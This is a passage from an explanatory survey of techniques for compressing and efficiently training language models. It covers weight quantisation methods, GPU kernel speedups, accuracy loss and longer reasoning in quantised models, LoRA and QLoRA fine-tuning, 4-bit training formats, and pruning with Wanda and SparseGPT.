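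Storing the important weights at 16 bits would protect them, but as *Towards Green AI* (2026) explains, mixing precisions complicates the calculation for the hardware. AWQ instead multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged.

Doubling helps the weight of 0.05 from the earlier example, which four-bit rounding turned into zero. The doubled weight, 0.10, rounds to q = 1, which stands for 0.129. Because its input is halved, the weight acts like 0.064, which is much closer to 0.05 than zero is. The factor can't grow without limit, because a weight that became the largest in its group would raise the scale and make the rounding coarser for all the others.

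AWQ doesn't make the corrections that GPTQ makes, and its developers report that it doesn't overfit the sample texts. In their own software, TinyChat, quantised models ran 3.2 to 3.3 times faster on desktop and mobile GPUs than 16-bit versions did in the widely used Hugging Face library.

### Rotations and codebooks

Two methods from Cornell, *QuIP#* (2024) and *QTIP* (2024), aim for about 2 bits per weight. Both first multiply the weight matrix on each side by a rotation, which mixes every weight with many others. In a row of 4,096 weights, an outlier of 9.0 adds or subtracts only 9/√4096 ≈ 0.14 at each position. The model can undo the rotations when it runs, so the rotations themselves cause no error. After rotation, the weights closely follow a bell curve whatever their original distribution, so the same compression scheme suits every layer.

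QuIP# then quantises eight weights at a time. At 2 bits each, eight weights have 16 bits, enough to select one of 65,536 patterns from a list called a codebook. Rounding each weight to one of four levels also gives 65,536 patterns, but they form a grid, and many of its corners lie where weights seldom fall. QuIP# instead takes its patterns from the E8 lattice, the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, as *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains.

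Longer patterns would be more accurate still, but a codebook doubles in size with every additional bit. QTIP avoids storing a codebook by letting neighbouring weights share bits. *BCJR-QAT* (2026) describes a small version with 16 states, each standing for one value. Four bits determine the state, and each new weight adds two bits and drops the two oldest. Each weight therefore adds only 2 bits of storage but can take one of 16 values, although the previous weight limits the choice to four of them.

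When the model is quantised, the Viterbi algorithm finds the best sequence of states. Good quality requires at least about 12 bits per state, or 4,096 states. QTIP calculates each state's value from its bits, so the GPU needs no large table. The GPU can also decode many weights in parallel, because each weight depends only on its own short run of bits.

Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 4 Bits*, a study from Microsoft, measured how much each step contributes. For the weights of Llama-3.1-8B at 2 bits, the squared error as a percentage of the squared weights was:

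| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced levels, original weights | 28.1% |
| Evenly spaced levels, rotated weights | 25.0% |
| Best possible four levels, rotated weights | 11.8% |
| Best codebook for eight weights at a time, rotated weights | 8.0% |
| Theoretical minimum for a bell curve | 6.25% |

Rotation alone achieved little at 2 bits. Most of the improvement came from placing the levels well and from coding several weights together.

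In seven question-answering tests, the accuracy of models compressed by rounding each weight separately fell to about 29%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Codebook versions scored about 63 to 66%, against 71 to 73% for the original models. But on tasks that require longer answers, the 2-bit codebook versions kept only 51% of the original score for Phi-4-mini and 62% for Llama-3.1-8B, while a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model lost nothing.

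Some of the published success at 2 bits comes from further training. *CurveTQ* (2026) points out that the best-known results for QuIP# and QTIP include fine-tuning, which matters more than the choice of code. Most of the gain over plain levels still comes from the codebook. In the Microsoft study, 2-bit Phi-4-mini scored 61.8% before fine-tuning and 63.8% after.

### Why speed depends on GPU code

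For a single user, 4-bit weights could in principle make generation nearly four times faster than 16-bit weights. But common GPUs can't multiply a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit activation directly, so the code has to convert each weight back to 16 bits first. If that conversion is slow, it can take up all the time saved by reading smaller weights from memory.

Han and Qu (2026), in *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate*, compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B at the University of Washington. They used RTX A5000 cards, which have 24 GB of memory each and are common in university clusters. GPTQ reduced the model's weights from 16 GB to 5.7 GB, but the 4-bit model was slower than the 16-bit one with the default GPU code in Hugging Face's software. With 16 simultaneous requests, it produced 138 tokens per second instead of 192, and with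 64 it produced 205 instead of 241, though these were single runs.

Marlin, a specialised piece of GPU code, combines the conversion with the multiplication and does both while the next weights are on their way from memory. Han and Qu compared 4-bit weights under Marlin with 16-bit weights in the same serving software, vLLM, on one card:

| Simultaneous requests | 16-bit, tokens per second | 4-bit with Marlin, tokens per second | Speedup |
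|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 309 | 740 | 2.40 |
| 16 | 597 | 1,350 | 2.26 |
| 32 | 1,115 | 2,048 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 1,898 | 2,574 | 1.36 |

The speed advantage of quantisation shrinks as the number of simultaneous requests grows, because reading the weights then takes up less of the total time. Marlin still multiplies at 16 bits, so quantisation doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

Published speedups often combine several changes. In a single run with 64 requests, switching from the 16-bit model in the Hugging Face set-up to Marlin and vLLM made generation 10.6 times faster. Under matched conditions, it was 2.58 times faster, a factor of 1.90 from the serving software multiplied by 1.36 from quantisation with Marlin. The test used ten prompts of about 12 tokens, so the factors could differ with long documents.

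Quantisation had a more dependable effect on capacity. The 16-bit model in the Hugging Face set-up ran out of memory at 96 simultaneous requests in all three attempts, while the 4-bit versions handled 256, the most that Han and Qu tried. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also fitted on two of the 24 GB cards at 4 bits, whereas its weights alone would need six at 16 bits.

### How much accuracy survives

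In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) made one of the broadest comparisons, covering 76 quantised configurations. They applied four methods to ten models from five families and ran 11 benchmarks, for a total of over 800 evaluations. They measured the share of its original score that each model retained, after subtracting the score expected from guessing from both results. A model that falls from 65% to 55% on a test with four options per question retains (55 − 25)/(65 − 25) = 75%.

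Their results for GPTQ on the Qwen3 family show how retention depends on both precision and size:

| Bits per weight | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 101% | 101% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 71% | 81% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| 3 | 31% | 44% | 72% | 81% | 88% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Quantising to 4 bits does little harm to the larger models in this table, but the smallest loses over a quarter of its score. At 2 bits, being larger no longer protects a model, and the damage is far worse than the modest rise in perplexity that GPTQ caused in OPT-175B at about 2.2 bits. OPT-175B is more than ten times the size of the largest Qwen3 model in the table, and perplexity on ordinary text is a less demanding test than answering questions correctly.

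The choice of method matters most at 3 bits. Going from 4 bits to 3 lowered retention by a median of 43.7 percentage points with plain rounding, 12.7 with GPTQ, 10.8 with AWQ and 5.9 with SpQR, which, like LLM.int8(), keeps outliers at higher precision. Neither GPTQ nor AWQ was consistently better. At 3 bits, retention was higher with GPTQ for Llama-2-7B (82% against 73%) and with AWQ for Llama-3-8B (73% against 68%).

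Quantisation also lowered scores more on some tasks than on others. At 3 bits, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 kept 55% of its score on common-sense questions, but only 21% on reasoning and 16% on factual knowledge.

To explain why larger models tolerate more, Zhou and colleagues followed the error from layer to layer. It roughly obeys

R(next layer) ≈ G × R + Q

where R is the error entering a layer relative to the signal, Q is the new error from that layer's own rounded weights, and G is the factor by which the layer amplifies the error it receives. Even a slight amplification adds up, since a G of 1.1 over 20 layers would multiply an early error by almost seven. In the small Qwen3 models, G stayed above 1 through much of the middle of the network. In the larger ones it was mostly close to 1 or slightly below, and Q was smaller as well.

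### Longer and looping reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so rounding errors have more chances to cause mistakes. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested five such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks. They quantised the models with GPTQ and AWQ at 3 and 4 bits, and with FlatQuant, which also quantises activations and the key-value cache, at 4 and 8 bits.

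Across 28 pairs of a model and a quantisation setting, larger losses in accuracy tended to come with larger increases in reasoning length (rank correlation −0.73). In the most extreme case, 3-bit AWQ reduced the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.6% to 47.0%, while its average reasoning length grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. With 3-bit GPTQ, the same model scored 71.6% with 6,800 tokens.

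Lotfi and colleagues classified this model's wrong answers with the help of GPT-5, whose judgements agreed with human labels over 95% of the time. In 139 of the 265 errors under 3-bit AWQ, or 52%, the model had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. At 16 bits this happened in 19 of 72 errors. A longer text is more likely to contain the right answer by chance, so these counts alone don't prove that the model could still solve the problems.

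An experiment that changed the wording of the reasoning gives better evidence. The quantised model differed most from the original at points where the original's prediction of the next word was already uncertain. Words such as "wait" and "but" are common candidates there, and each can start another round of checking. When Lotfi and colleagues made 50 such words less likely, accuracy under 3-bit AWQ rose from 47.0% to 61.2% and the reasoning shrank to 12,900 tokens. Making the words more likely had the opposite effect. The team tried several penalties and chose the best for each configuration, which somewhat overstates the benefit, and the method recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to quantisation.

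Quantisation harmed larger models much less. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 65.5% over the five benchmarks with 3-bit GPTQ, compared with 63.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family at 16 bits. By a simple count of bits, the larger model's weights took about 5 GB and the smaller model's 14 GB. Someone with limited memory may therefore do better with a large model at 3 bits than a small one at 16.

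At 2 bits, the reasoning often fell into loops. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, tested two Qwen3 models with GPTQ and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 92.4% to 17.2% and the 32-billion-parameter model from 93.0% to 65.0%. The larger model lost only 2.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but fell from 70% to 17% on the 2026 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Some loops began before the model had found any answer. In others, the model had an answer but kept checking and restating it until it ran out of tokens.

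QuIP# and similar methods might do better, but Alimaskina and colleagues couldn't test them at scale because the available versions didn't work with current serving software.

### When longer answers cancel the savings

The time to answer a question is the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. If quantisation makes token generation 1.3 times faster but the answer uses 30% more tokens, the user waits just as long.

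This can happen even at 4 bits. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, ran a set of reasoning problems on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The 4-bit version took 292 seconds and the 16-bit version 285, although the 4-bit GPU code produced tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times faster. Averaged over six reasoning benchmarks, the results for two models were:

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Change in reasoning length |
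|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16-bit | 72.5% | – |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 71.6% | +12% |
| | 3-bit GPTQ | 67.1% | +49% |
| | 3-bit AWQ | 45.7% | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16-bit | 74.8% | – |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 74.6% | +4% |
| | 3-bit GPTQ | 74.7% | +19% |
| | 3-bit AWQ | 68.4% | +33% |

Most of the benchmarks had only 100 questions, so differences of a point or two in accuracy mean little. Accuracy scores also miss some drawbacks of quantisation. With 3-bit GPTQ, the larger model answered as accurately as the original but wrote a fifth more text.

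On a shared server, longer reasoning also slows down other users, because each unfinished text keeps its key-value cache in memory. Lian and colleagues simulated this with 64 simultaneous requests on an H100. When the reasoning grew by 10%, the server completed about 15% fewer requests per second. The slowest tenth of users waited at least 1,400 seconds for the first visible word of the answer, up from at least 1,050.

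Loops make the problem far worse. Alimaskina and colleagues found that average output length rose from about 1,800 to 12,200 tokens in model and benchmark combinations where 2-bit reasoning became unstable without collapsing completely. When serving one user at a time, the 2-bit models took more than four times as long as the 16-bit ones, despite being faster per token. On easy tasks where the reasoning stayed stable, they were 2.6 times faster. Tests that cut answers off at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens underestimate much of the extra length and time because they stop the loops early.

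Alimaskina and colleagues also tried to recover answers when the model got stuck in a loop. Their software stopped the model if the same run of 20 tokens appeared four times within about 1,000 tokens. It returned the model's answer if there already was one, and otherwise started again at 16 bits. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%, but much of the improvement came from the 16-bit model. Across the group of worst cases, including this one, the combined system was only 9% faster than using 16 bits from the start, and it had to keep both versions available.

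Choosing more suitable sample texts is a remedy that needs less compute. When Lian and colleagues quantised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 3 bits using GPTQ and Wikipedia text, it averaged 28% accuracy and 30,000 tokens of reasoning. When they instead used mathematical reasoning generated by the original model, the figures were 65% and 12,000 tokens. GPTQ corrects errors based on the sample inputs, and Wikipedia articles evidently differed too much from the inputs that occur during reasoning. Quantisation-aware training did slightly better, with 68% and 9,500 tokens, but required a further round of training.

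## Fine-tuning and training at low precision

Researchers also use low precision during training. Some methods fine-tune a small number of added weights on top of a frozen 4-bit model, some simulate rounding while the model's weights are being trained, and some do most of the arithmetic of pre-training in 4 bits. Fine-tuning on 4-bit weights works on ordinary GPUs, but 4-bit arithmetic saves time only on recent chips designed for it.

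### Training a small addition to a frozen model

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so it needs the same 16 bytes per parameter as pre-training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights alone. Their method, low-rank adaptation, came from Microsoft. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, it changes a layer's output from Wx to

Wx + BAx

where x is the input, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number such as 4 or 16. Training adjusts only A and B, which together form an adapter. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and the model starts out unchanged.

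A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B together have 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Every column of the change to W must then be a mixture of the same 16 columns. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task rarely needs more than this. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 355-million-parameter model RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with 0.8 million trained parameters and 88.9 with full fine-tuning.

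Frozen weights need no gradients and no running averages for Adam. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA reduced training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, about the size of the weights alone at 16 bits. The saving in compute is smaller because the software still has to run the forward calculation and pass the error back through every layer, which takes about four of the usual six operations per parameter per token. Training speed rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per GPU. After training, a user can add the update BA to the frozen weights W, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

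### Fine-tuning on 4-bit weights

With LoRA, the frozen weights take up most of the remaining memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), a University of Washington project, stored them at 4 bits and kept the adapters at 16. To compute each layer, the software converts its weights back to 16 bits, multiplies, and passes the gradients through to the adapters. This reduced the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, so the job could run on one professional GPU instead of ten 80 GB cards.

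QLoRA spaces its 16 levels unevenly so that, if the weights follow a bell curve, about the same number round to each level. Storing a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights would add 0.5 bits per weight. QLoRA also quantises these scales, which cuts the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight and saves about 3 GB in the 65-billion-parameter model.

Researchers usually attached adapters only to the query and value matrices, but Dettmers and colleagues had to attach them to all the linear layers to match full fine-tuning. The extra adapters use little memory. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a typical set took 26 MB, compared with 5,048 MB for the 4-bit weights.

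Because QLoRA needs little memory, the group could fine-tune more than 1,000 models. Its best chatbot, Guanaco 65B, was fine-tuned in 24 hours on one GPU and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a benchmark graded by GPT-4. However, the QLoRA paper described chatbot benchmarks of the time as untrustworthy. Most of its comparisons with full fine-tuning used models of at most 3 billion parameters.

A standard adapter starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with all the errors that quantisation introduced. *CLoQ* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the University at Albany and IBM, instead chooses starting values for the adapter matrices A and B that bring each quantised layer as close as possible to the original. It consistently beat other ways of fine-tuning quantised models with LoRA, especially at 2 bits.

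### Simulating rounding during training

In quantisation-aware training, the model computes its predictions with rounded weights, while the training software keeps and updates a precise copy of each weight. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and training with it would stall.

The straight-through estimator gets around this by treating rounding as if it had a slope of one. In the notation of Rahimifar, Darabi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization*, the rule is

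∂L/∂X ≈ ∂L/∂X̂

where L is the loss, X the precise values and X̂ the rounded ones. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.3. If a larger weight would lower the loss, each update might add 0.004 to the precise copy. After three updates the copy stands at 0.352, and the model starts using 0.4.

Rounding only the weights during training lets them adapt to rounding but doesn't reduce the compute training needs. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues explain in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) that a GPU can multiply two sets of numbers at low precision only if both are in that precision. To save compute, training has to round the activations too, and the gradients in the backward pass.

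### Four-bit numbers with shared scales

A 4-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. Its possible values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply such numbers two to three times as fast as 8-bit ones, according to the company's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

4-bit formats have so few values that they need scales to cover a useful range. In MXFP4, an open industry standard, each block of 32 numbers shares one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. In Nvidia's format, NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale that can take finer steps, and the whole matrix has a further 32-bit scale. Counting the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

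For a block that contains 0.9, −0.3, 0.12 and 0.05, the ideal scale would be 0.9/6 = 0.15. MXFP4 has to use 0.25 if it is to avoid cutting off the largest value. NVFP4 can use 0.156, leaving aside the scale for the whole matrix:

| Original value | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| −0.3 | −0.25 | −0.31 |
| 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 |

The total squared error with NVFP4 is about a quarter of that with MXFP4. When Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model in each format, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss.

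Training with four-bit arithmetic still requires most of the memory that training at higher precision does. Nvidia's method stores the main copy of the weights, the accumulated gradients and Adam's averages at 32 bits, so it usually won't let a group train a model that was previously too large for its GPUs.

### Why gradients are harder to round

Training a linear layer involves three matrix multiplications. One produces the layer's output in the forward pass. In the backward pass, a second carries the error to the previous layer and a third computes the gradient for the layer's weights.

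Weights can adapt to rounding during training, but gradients are recomputed at every step. Random errors in them largely cancel out over thousands of steps, while errors in a consistent direction add up. Rounding to the nearest value can cause consistent errors. For example, a gradient that is a tenth of the smallest nonzero value the format can represent always becomes zero, so the weight never moves. Stochastic rounding instead rounds it up to that smallest value one time in ten and down to zero the other nine, which is correct on average.

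The drawback of stochastic rounding is extra noise. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) gives a mean squared error of 0.0235 for stochastic rounding and 0.0090 for rounding to the nearest value, for normally distributed data in NVFP4. Most methods therefore use stochastic rounding only in the backward pass.

Shared scales can also cause a mismatch between the forward and backward calculations. The backward calculation uses the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so a weight can fall into a different block and receive a different scale. The gradients are then calculated for a slightly different model from the one that made the predictions. Square blocks solve this because they contain the same weights after the swap. Rahimifar and colleagues used them for models of up to 30 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens, and reached a loss within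 about 1% of that of 16-bit training. But a 16 × 16 block has one scale for 256 weights instead of one for every 16, which makes the rounding coarser.

### Quartet

Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, developed a way to do all three multiplications in MXFP4. They worked at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) and ETH Zurich, where some of them had also worked on GPTQ. For each linear layer, Quartet takes these steps:

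1. Rotate the inputs and weights in blocks of 32, which spreads out outliers much as the rotations in QuIP# do.
2. Choose scales that minimise the mean squared error, even if they cut off a few large values. Round to the nearest 4-bit values, multiply, and record which values were too large.
3. In the backward calculation, apply a random rotation to the gradients and to the stored 4-bit matrices, and round the results stochastically.
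4. Do the two backward multiplications in 4 bits, drop the gradients for the values that were too large, and undo the rotation from the first step.

To compare training methods, Castro and colleagues added two factors to the usual scaling law:

L = (A/(N × eff_N)^α + B/(D × eff_D)^β)^γ + E

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. eff_N is the share of parameters that remains effective after rounding in the forward pass, and eff_D is the share of training data that remains effective after rounding in the backward pass. Quartet scored 0.64 for eff_N and 0.94 for eff_D, so a 1-billion-parameter model trained with it should perform like a 640-million-parameter model trained on 6% less text. The strongest earlier 4-bit method scored 0.50 and 0.15.

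One experiment shows how much consistent errors matter. When the group used the forward pass's rounding method in the backward pass too, the mean squared error was less than half that of stochastic rounding, but eff_D was only 0.18, compared with 0.85 for stochastic rounding.

For a given model and dataset, 8-bit training still reaches a lower loss, so Quartet's advantage is speed. If 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast, a group can train a model with twice as many parameters on the same text in the same time. The larger model counts as 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 times the original size, and the text as 0.94 times its original length. The gain in size outweighs the loss in data for models trained on a lot of text per parameter, because they benefit more from extra parameters than from extra data. By this calculation, 4-bit training could have been the better choice for models like Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

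On an RTX 5090, a Blackwell gaming card, Quartet's code ran up to 2.4 times as fast as 8-bit code in the forward pass and 1.6 times as fast in the backward pass, or about 1.8 times as fast overall. These figures come from timing individual layers and adding up the results for one transformer block, and a complete training run also spends time on other operations. The scaling law is based on models with 30 to 200 million parameters. The group also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, but only to check that training stayed stable, so the conclusion about Llama 3 is a long extrapolation.

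### Four-bit training at larger scale

Nvidia tested the idea by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and trained a second copy with 8-bit arithmetic for comparison. By the 6ND rule, each run took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 48 years on the four A100s from the earlier examples. The method in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* combines stochastic rounding of gradients, square blocks for weights and random rotations in one of the two backward multiplications. It also keeps attention and 16% of the linear layers at higher precision. Leaving out any of the first three techniques, or keeping fewer layers at higher precision, raised the loss.

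The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. The 4-bit model scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% against 62.62%), and slightly better in mathematics. In programming it averaged 56.7% against 59.5%, a gap Nvidia suspects is noise. The report doesn't measure how much time 4-bit training saved.

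The ISTA group then moved to NVFP4 and looked for a less noisy alternative to stochastic rounding. Panferov and colleagues rotate the gradients at random, round them to the nearest values and then correct each block's scale so that the result is right on average. Only the scales need stochastic rounding. The mean squared error is 0.0094, almost as low as for rounding to the nearest value without the correction. Their largest test trained a model with 1.9 billion parameters on 38 billion tokens, which would take the same four A100s about ten days at 16 bits.

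Researchers from Nvidia and ISTA then compared the two approaches directly in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token, on up to 1 trillion tokens each. They added the ISTA group's techniques and a better way to choose scales to Nvidia's method. This reduced the gap in final loss from 16-bit training by 0.24 percentage points, to less than 1.2%, for the first model and by 0.36 points, to less than 0.81%, for the second. Repeated runs differed by at most about 0.06%, so the gains in loss are real, but most differences on benchmarks were within the noise.

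The comparison also showed that short tests can mislead. In the mixture-of-experts model, the ranking of methods settled only well after 150 billion tokens, and methods that later proved weaker often led at first. Training of the 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer at 4 bits broke down after 300 billion tokens, although a similar method had worked in small models. Agrusa and colleagues describe their experiments as medium-scale and leave open whether the combined method would keep its advantage in larger runs.

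Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026), in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, suggest a way to avoid the high-precision layers. A scale is never negative, so the sign bit in NVFP4's block scales goes unused. They use it as an extra exponent bit, which raises the largest possible scale from 448 to 61,440. With this format they trained the same type of 8-billion-parameter model with all internal linear layers at 4 bits and no rotations, and reached a lower loss than with Nvidia's method. But they ran each configuration once and stopped at 189 billion tokens, well before the point where the other model's training broke down.

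Nvidia has since used NVFP4 for models it releases:

| Test | Largest model | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Castro and colleagues | 200 million parameters (7 billion for stability only) | 25 to 800 per parameter |
| Panferov and colleagues | 1.9 billion | 38 billion |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, about 3 billion used per token | 1 trillion |
| Nvidia's comparison with 8-bit training | 12 billion | 10 trillion |
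| *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), an Nvidia model | 120 billion, 12 billion used per token | 25 trillion |

In a still larger test, reported in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia copied the model 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens into its 4-bit training run and trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens at 16 bits. The 4-bit run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. Because the copies had already been trained on trillions of tokens at 4 bits, the comparison doesn't measure how well a model trained at 16 bits from the start would have done.

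### Does more training data make quantisation harder?

Kumar and colleagues raised a concern about the common practice of training small models on a great deal of text. They trained 465 models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters, and quantised them afterwards. The resulting increase in loss roughly followed

δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where P is the number of bits per weight after quantisation and C, a, b and c are fitted constants. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on tokens per parameter, and it grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. Beyond a certain point, further training makes the quantised model worse even though the original keeps improving. A possible reason is that a model trained on more text packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it.

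If this held for large models, it would be a problem for groups that rely on compressing other people's models. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, twice as many as any model in the study. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it lost more accuracy at 3 bits than the older Llama-2-7B, but the two models differ in other ways too.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tested the claim on hundreds of intermediate versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. They found that the main cause was instead the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and which developers usually lower towards the end of training. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the damage from quantisation stayed roughly constant through about 10 trillion tokens at a fixed learning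 rate, then rose sharply once the rate began to fall.

Controlled experiments by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues support this. When they lowered the learning rate gradually, as the original study did, they reproduced its result. When they lowered it only at the end of training, the damage grew more slowly with data for a 70-million-parameter model, and a 160-million-parameter model suffered similar damage whether it trained on about 10 billion tokens or 100 billion.

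More data can therefore still do some harm, but much less than the original formula implies, and developers can limit it. Models trained at higher learning rates degraded less when quantised, with similar loss before quantisation. Averaging several versions of a model from the same training run also helped. In 4-bit pre-training, the loss gap widened as the learning rate fell, both in Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run and in the comparison by Agrusa and colleagues. Nvidia found that switching to 16 bits for the last phase of training, when the learning rate falls, narrowed the gap.

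Kumar and colleagues also estimated that the best precision for pre-training is 7 to 8 bits, assuming that compute falls in proportion to the number of bits. They predicted that training below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. Quartet's results are more favourable to 4 bits. The earlier estimate was based on integer formats, while Quartet uses floating-point numbers with shared scales and rotations, so the best precision seems to depend on the method.

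### Dependence on chip makers

LoRA and QLoRA do their arithmetic at 16 bits, so they run on the GPUs that university groups already have. Quartet and its successors save time only on chips with circuits for 4-bit floating-point multiplication, which the A100 and H100 lack. Gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 make these circuits affordable, but Nvidia decides which formats they support. Castro and colleagues chose MXFP4 for Quartet because it was then the only 4-bit floating-point format for which Blackwell chips supported all the multiplications they needed. Even on Blackwell, a straightforward version of their method would have been slower than ordinary 16-bit training, so they had to write specialised GPU code. Gifts from Nvidia and Google helped fund the work.

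Without suitable hardware, researchers can test accuracy but not speed. Rahimifar and colleagues had to simulate 4-bit arithmetic in software because their machines didn't support it. Hu, Luschi and Balanca had Blackwell chips but still had to simulate their new scale format, which they ask manufacturers to support. They found that removing the rotations and high-precision layers from Nvidia's method made training 21% faster on existing hardware. Their format might make it safe to remove them, but no one will get the extra speed with this format unless a chip maker builds the circuits for it.

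## Making small models from large ones

Pruning and distillation produce models with fewer weights, unlike quantisation. Distillation does this by training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. University groups can often afford both methods, but only because someone else, usually a company, has already paid to train the larger model.

### Why the smallest weights are the wrong ones to remove

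Magnitude pruning, the obvious way to prune a model, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. It can remove half the weights of a small image classifier with little loss of accuracy, but it fails on large language models. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) found that OPT-175B could lose only about 10% of its weights this way before its accuracy suffered. With half its weights removed, its perplexity rose from 8.35 to about 43,000.

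In pruning, as in AWQ, a weight matters more if it usually multiplies a large input, and some inputs in a language model are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore scored each weight by

score = |w| × ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the input that the weight multiplies, measured on sample texts. They called the method Wanda and developed it mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. Suppose that a unit has four weights and two of them have to go:

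| Weight | Typical size of input | Score | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | Kept | Kept |
| −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | Kept | Removed |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | Removed | Removed |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.00 | Removed | Kept |

Magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.05, even though that weight contributes the most to the output. If the inputs vary independently around zero, the mean squared error is 0.12² + 1.00² ≈ 1.01 with magnitude pruning and 0.03² + 0.12² ≈ 0.015 with Wanda.

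Wanda also compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights. With half of LLaMA-7B's weights removed, this gave a perplexity of 7.26, while comparing weights across a whole layer gave 7.95.

SparseGPT, developed at ISTA by Frantar and Alistarh, who had also worked on GPTQ, removes weights and adjusts those that remain. Deleting a weight amounts to rounding it to zero, so SparseGPT corrects the other weights in the same way as GPTQ. For example, if weights of 0.9 and 0.12 always receive the same input, it can delete the second and raise the first to 1.02. Removing weight w_m leaves an error of w_m²/[H⁻¹]_mm, where H is the same matrix as in GPTQ, and SparseGPT removes the weights for which this error is smallest. It works through the weight matrix from left to right and chooses which weights to remove in blocks of 128 columns,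 so each choice takes earlier corrections into account. Pruning a 175-billion-parameter model took about four hours on one A100.

SparseGPT's score would be the square of Wanda's if H contained only the size of each input and not how inputs vary together. Computing the scores for LLaMA-7B took 203 seconds with SparseGPT and 0.54 seconds with Wanda. With 50% of the weights removed, the two methods were about equally accurate, and adding corrections to Wanda brought no improvement. With 70% removed, the corrections lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7, compared with 5.68 for the original model.

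Larger models again tolerated compression better. When Wanda removed half of each model's weights, LLaMA-7B's average score on seven tests fell from 60.0% to 54.2%, while LLaMA-2-70B's stayed at about 67%. But the larger model's perplexity rose from 3.12 to 3.98, so the test scores did not reflect all of the damage.

### What hardware can do with zeros

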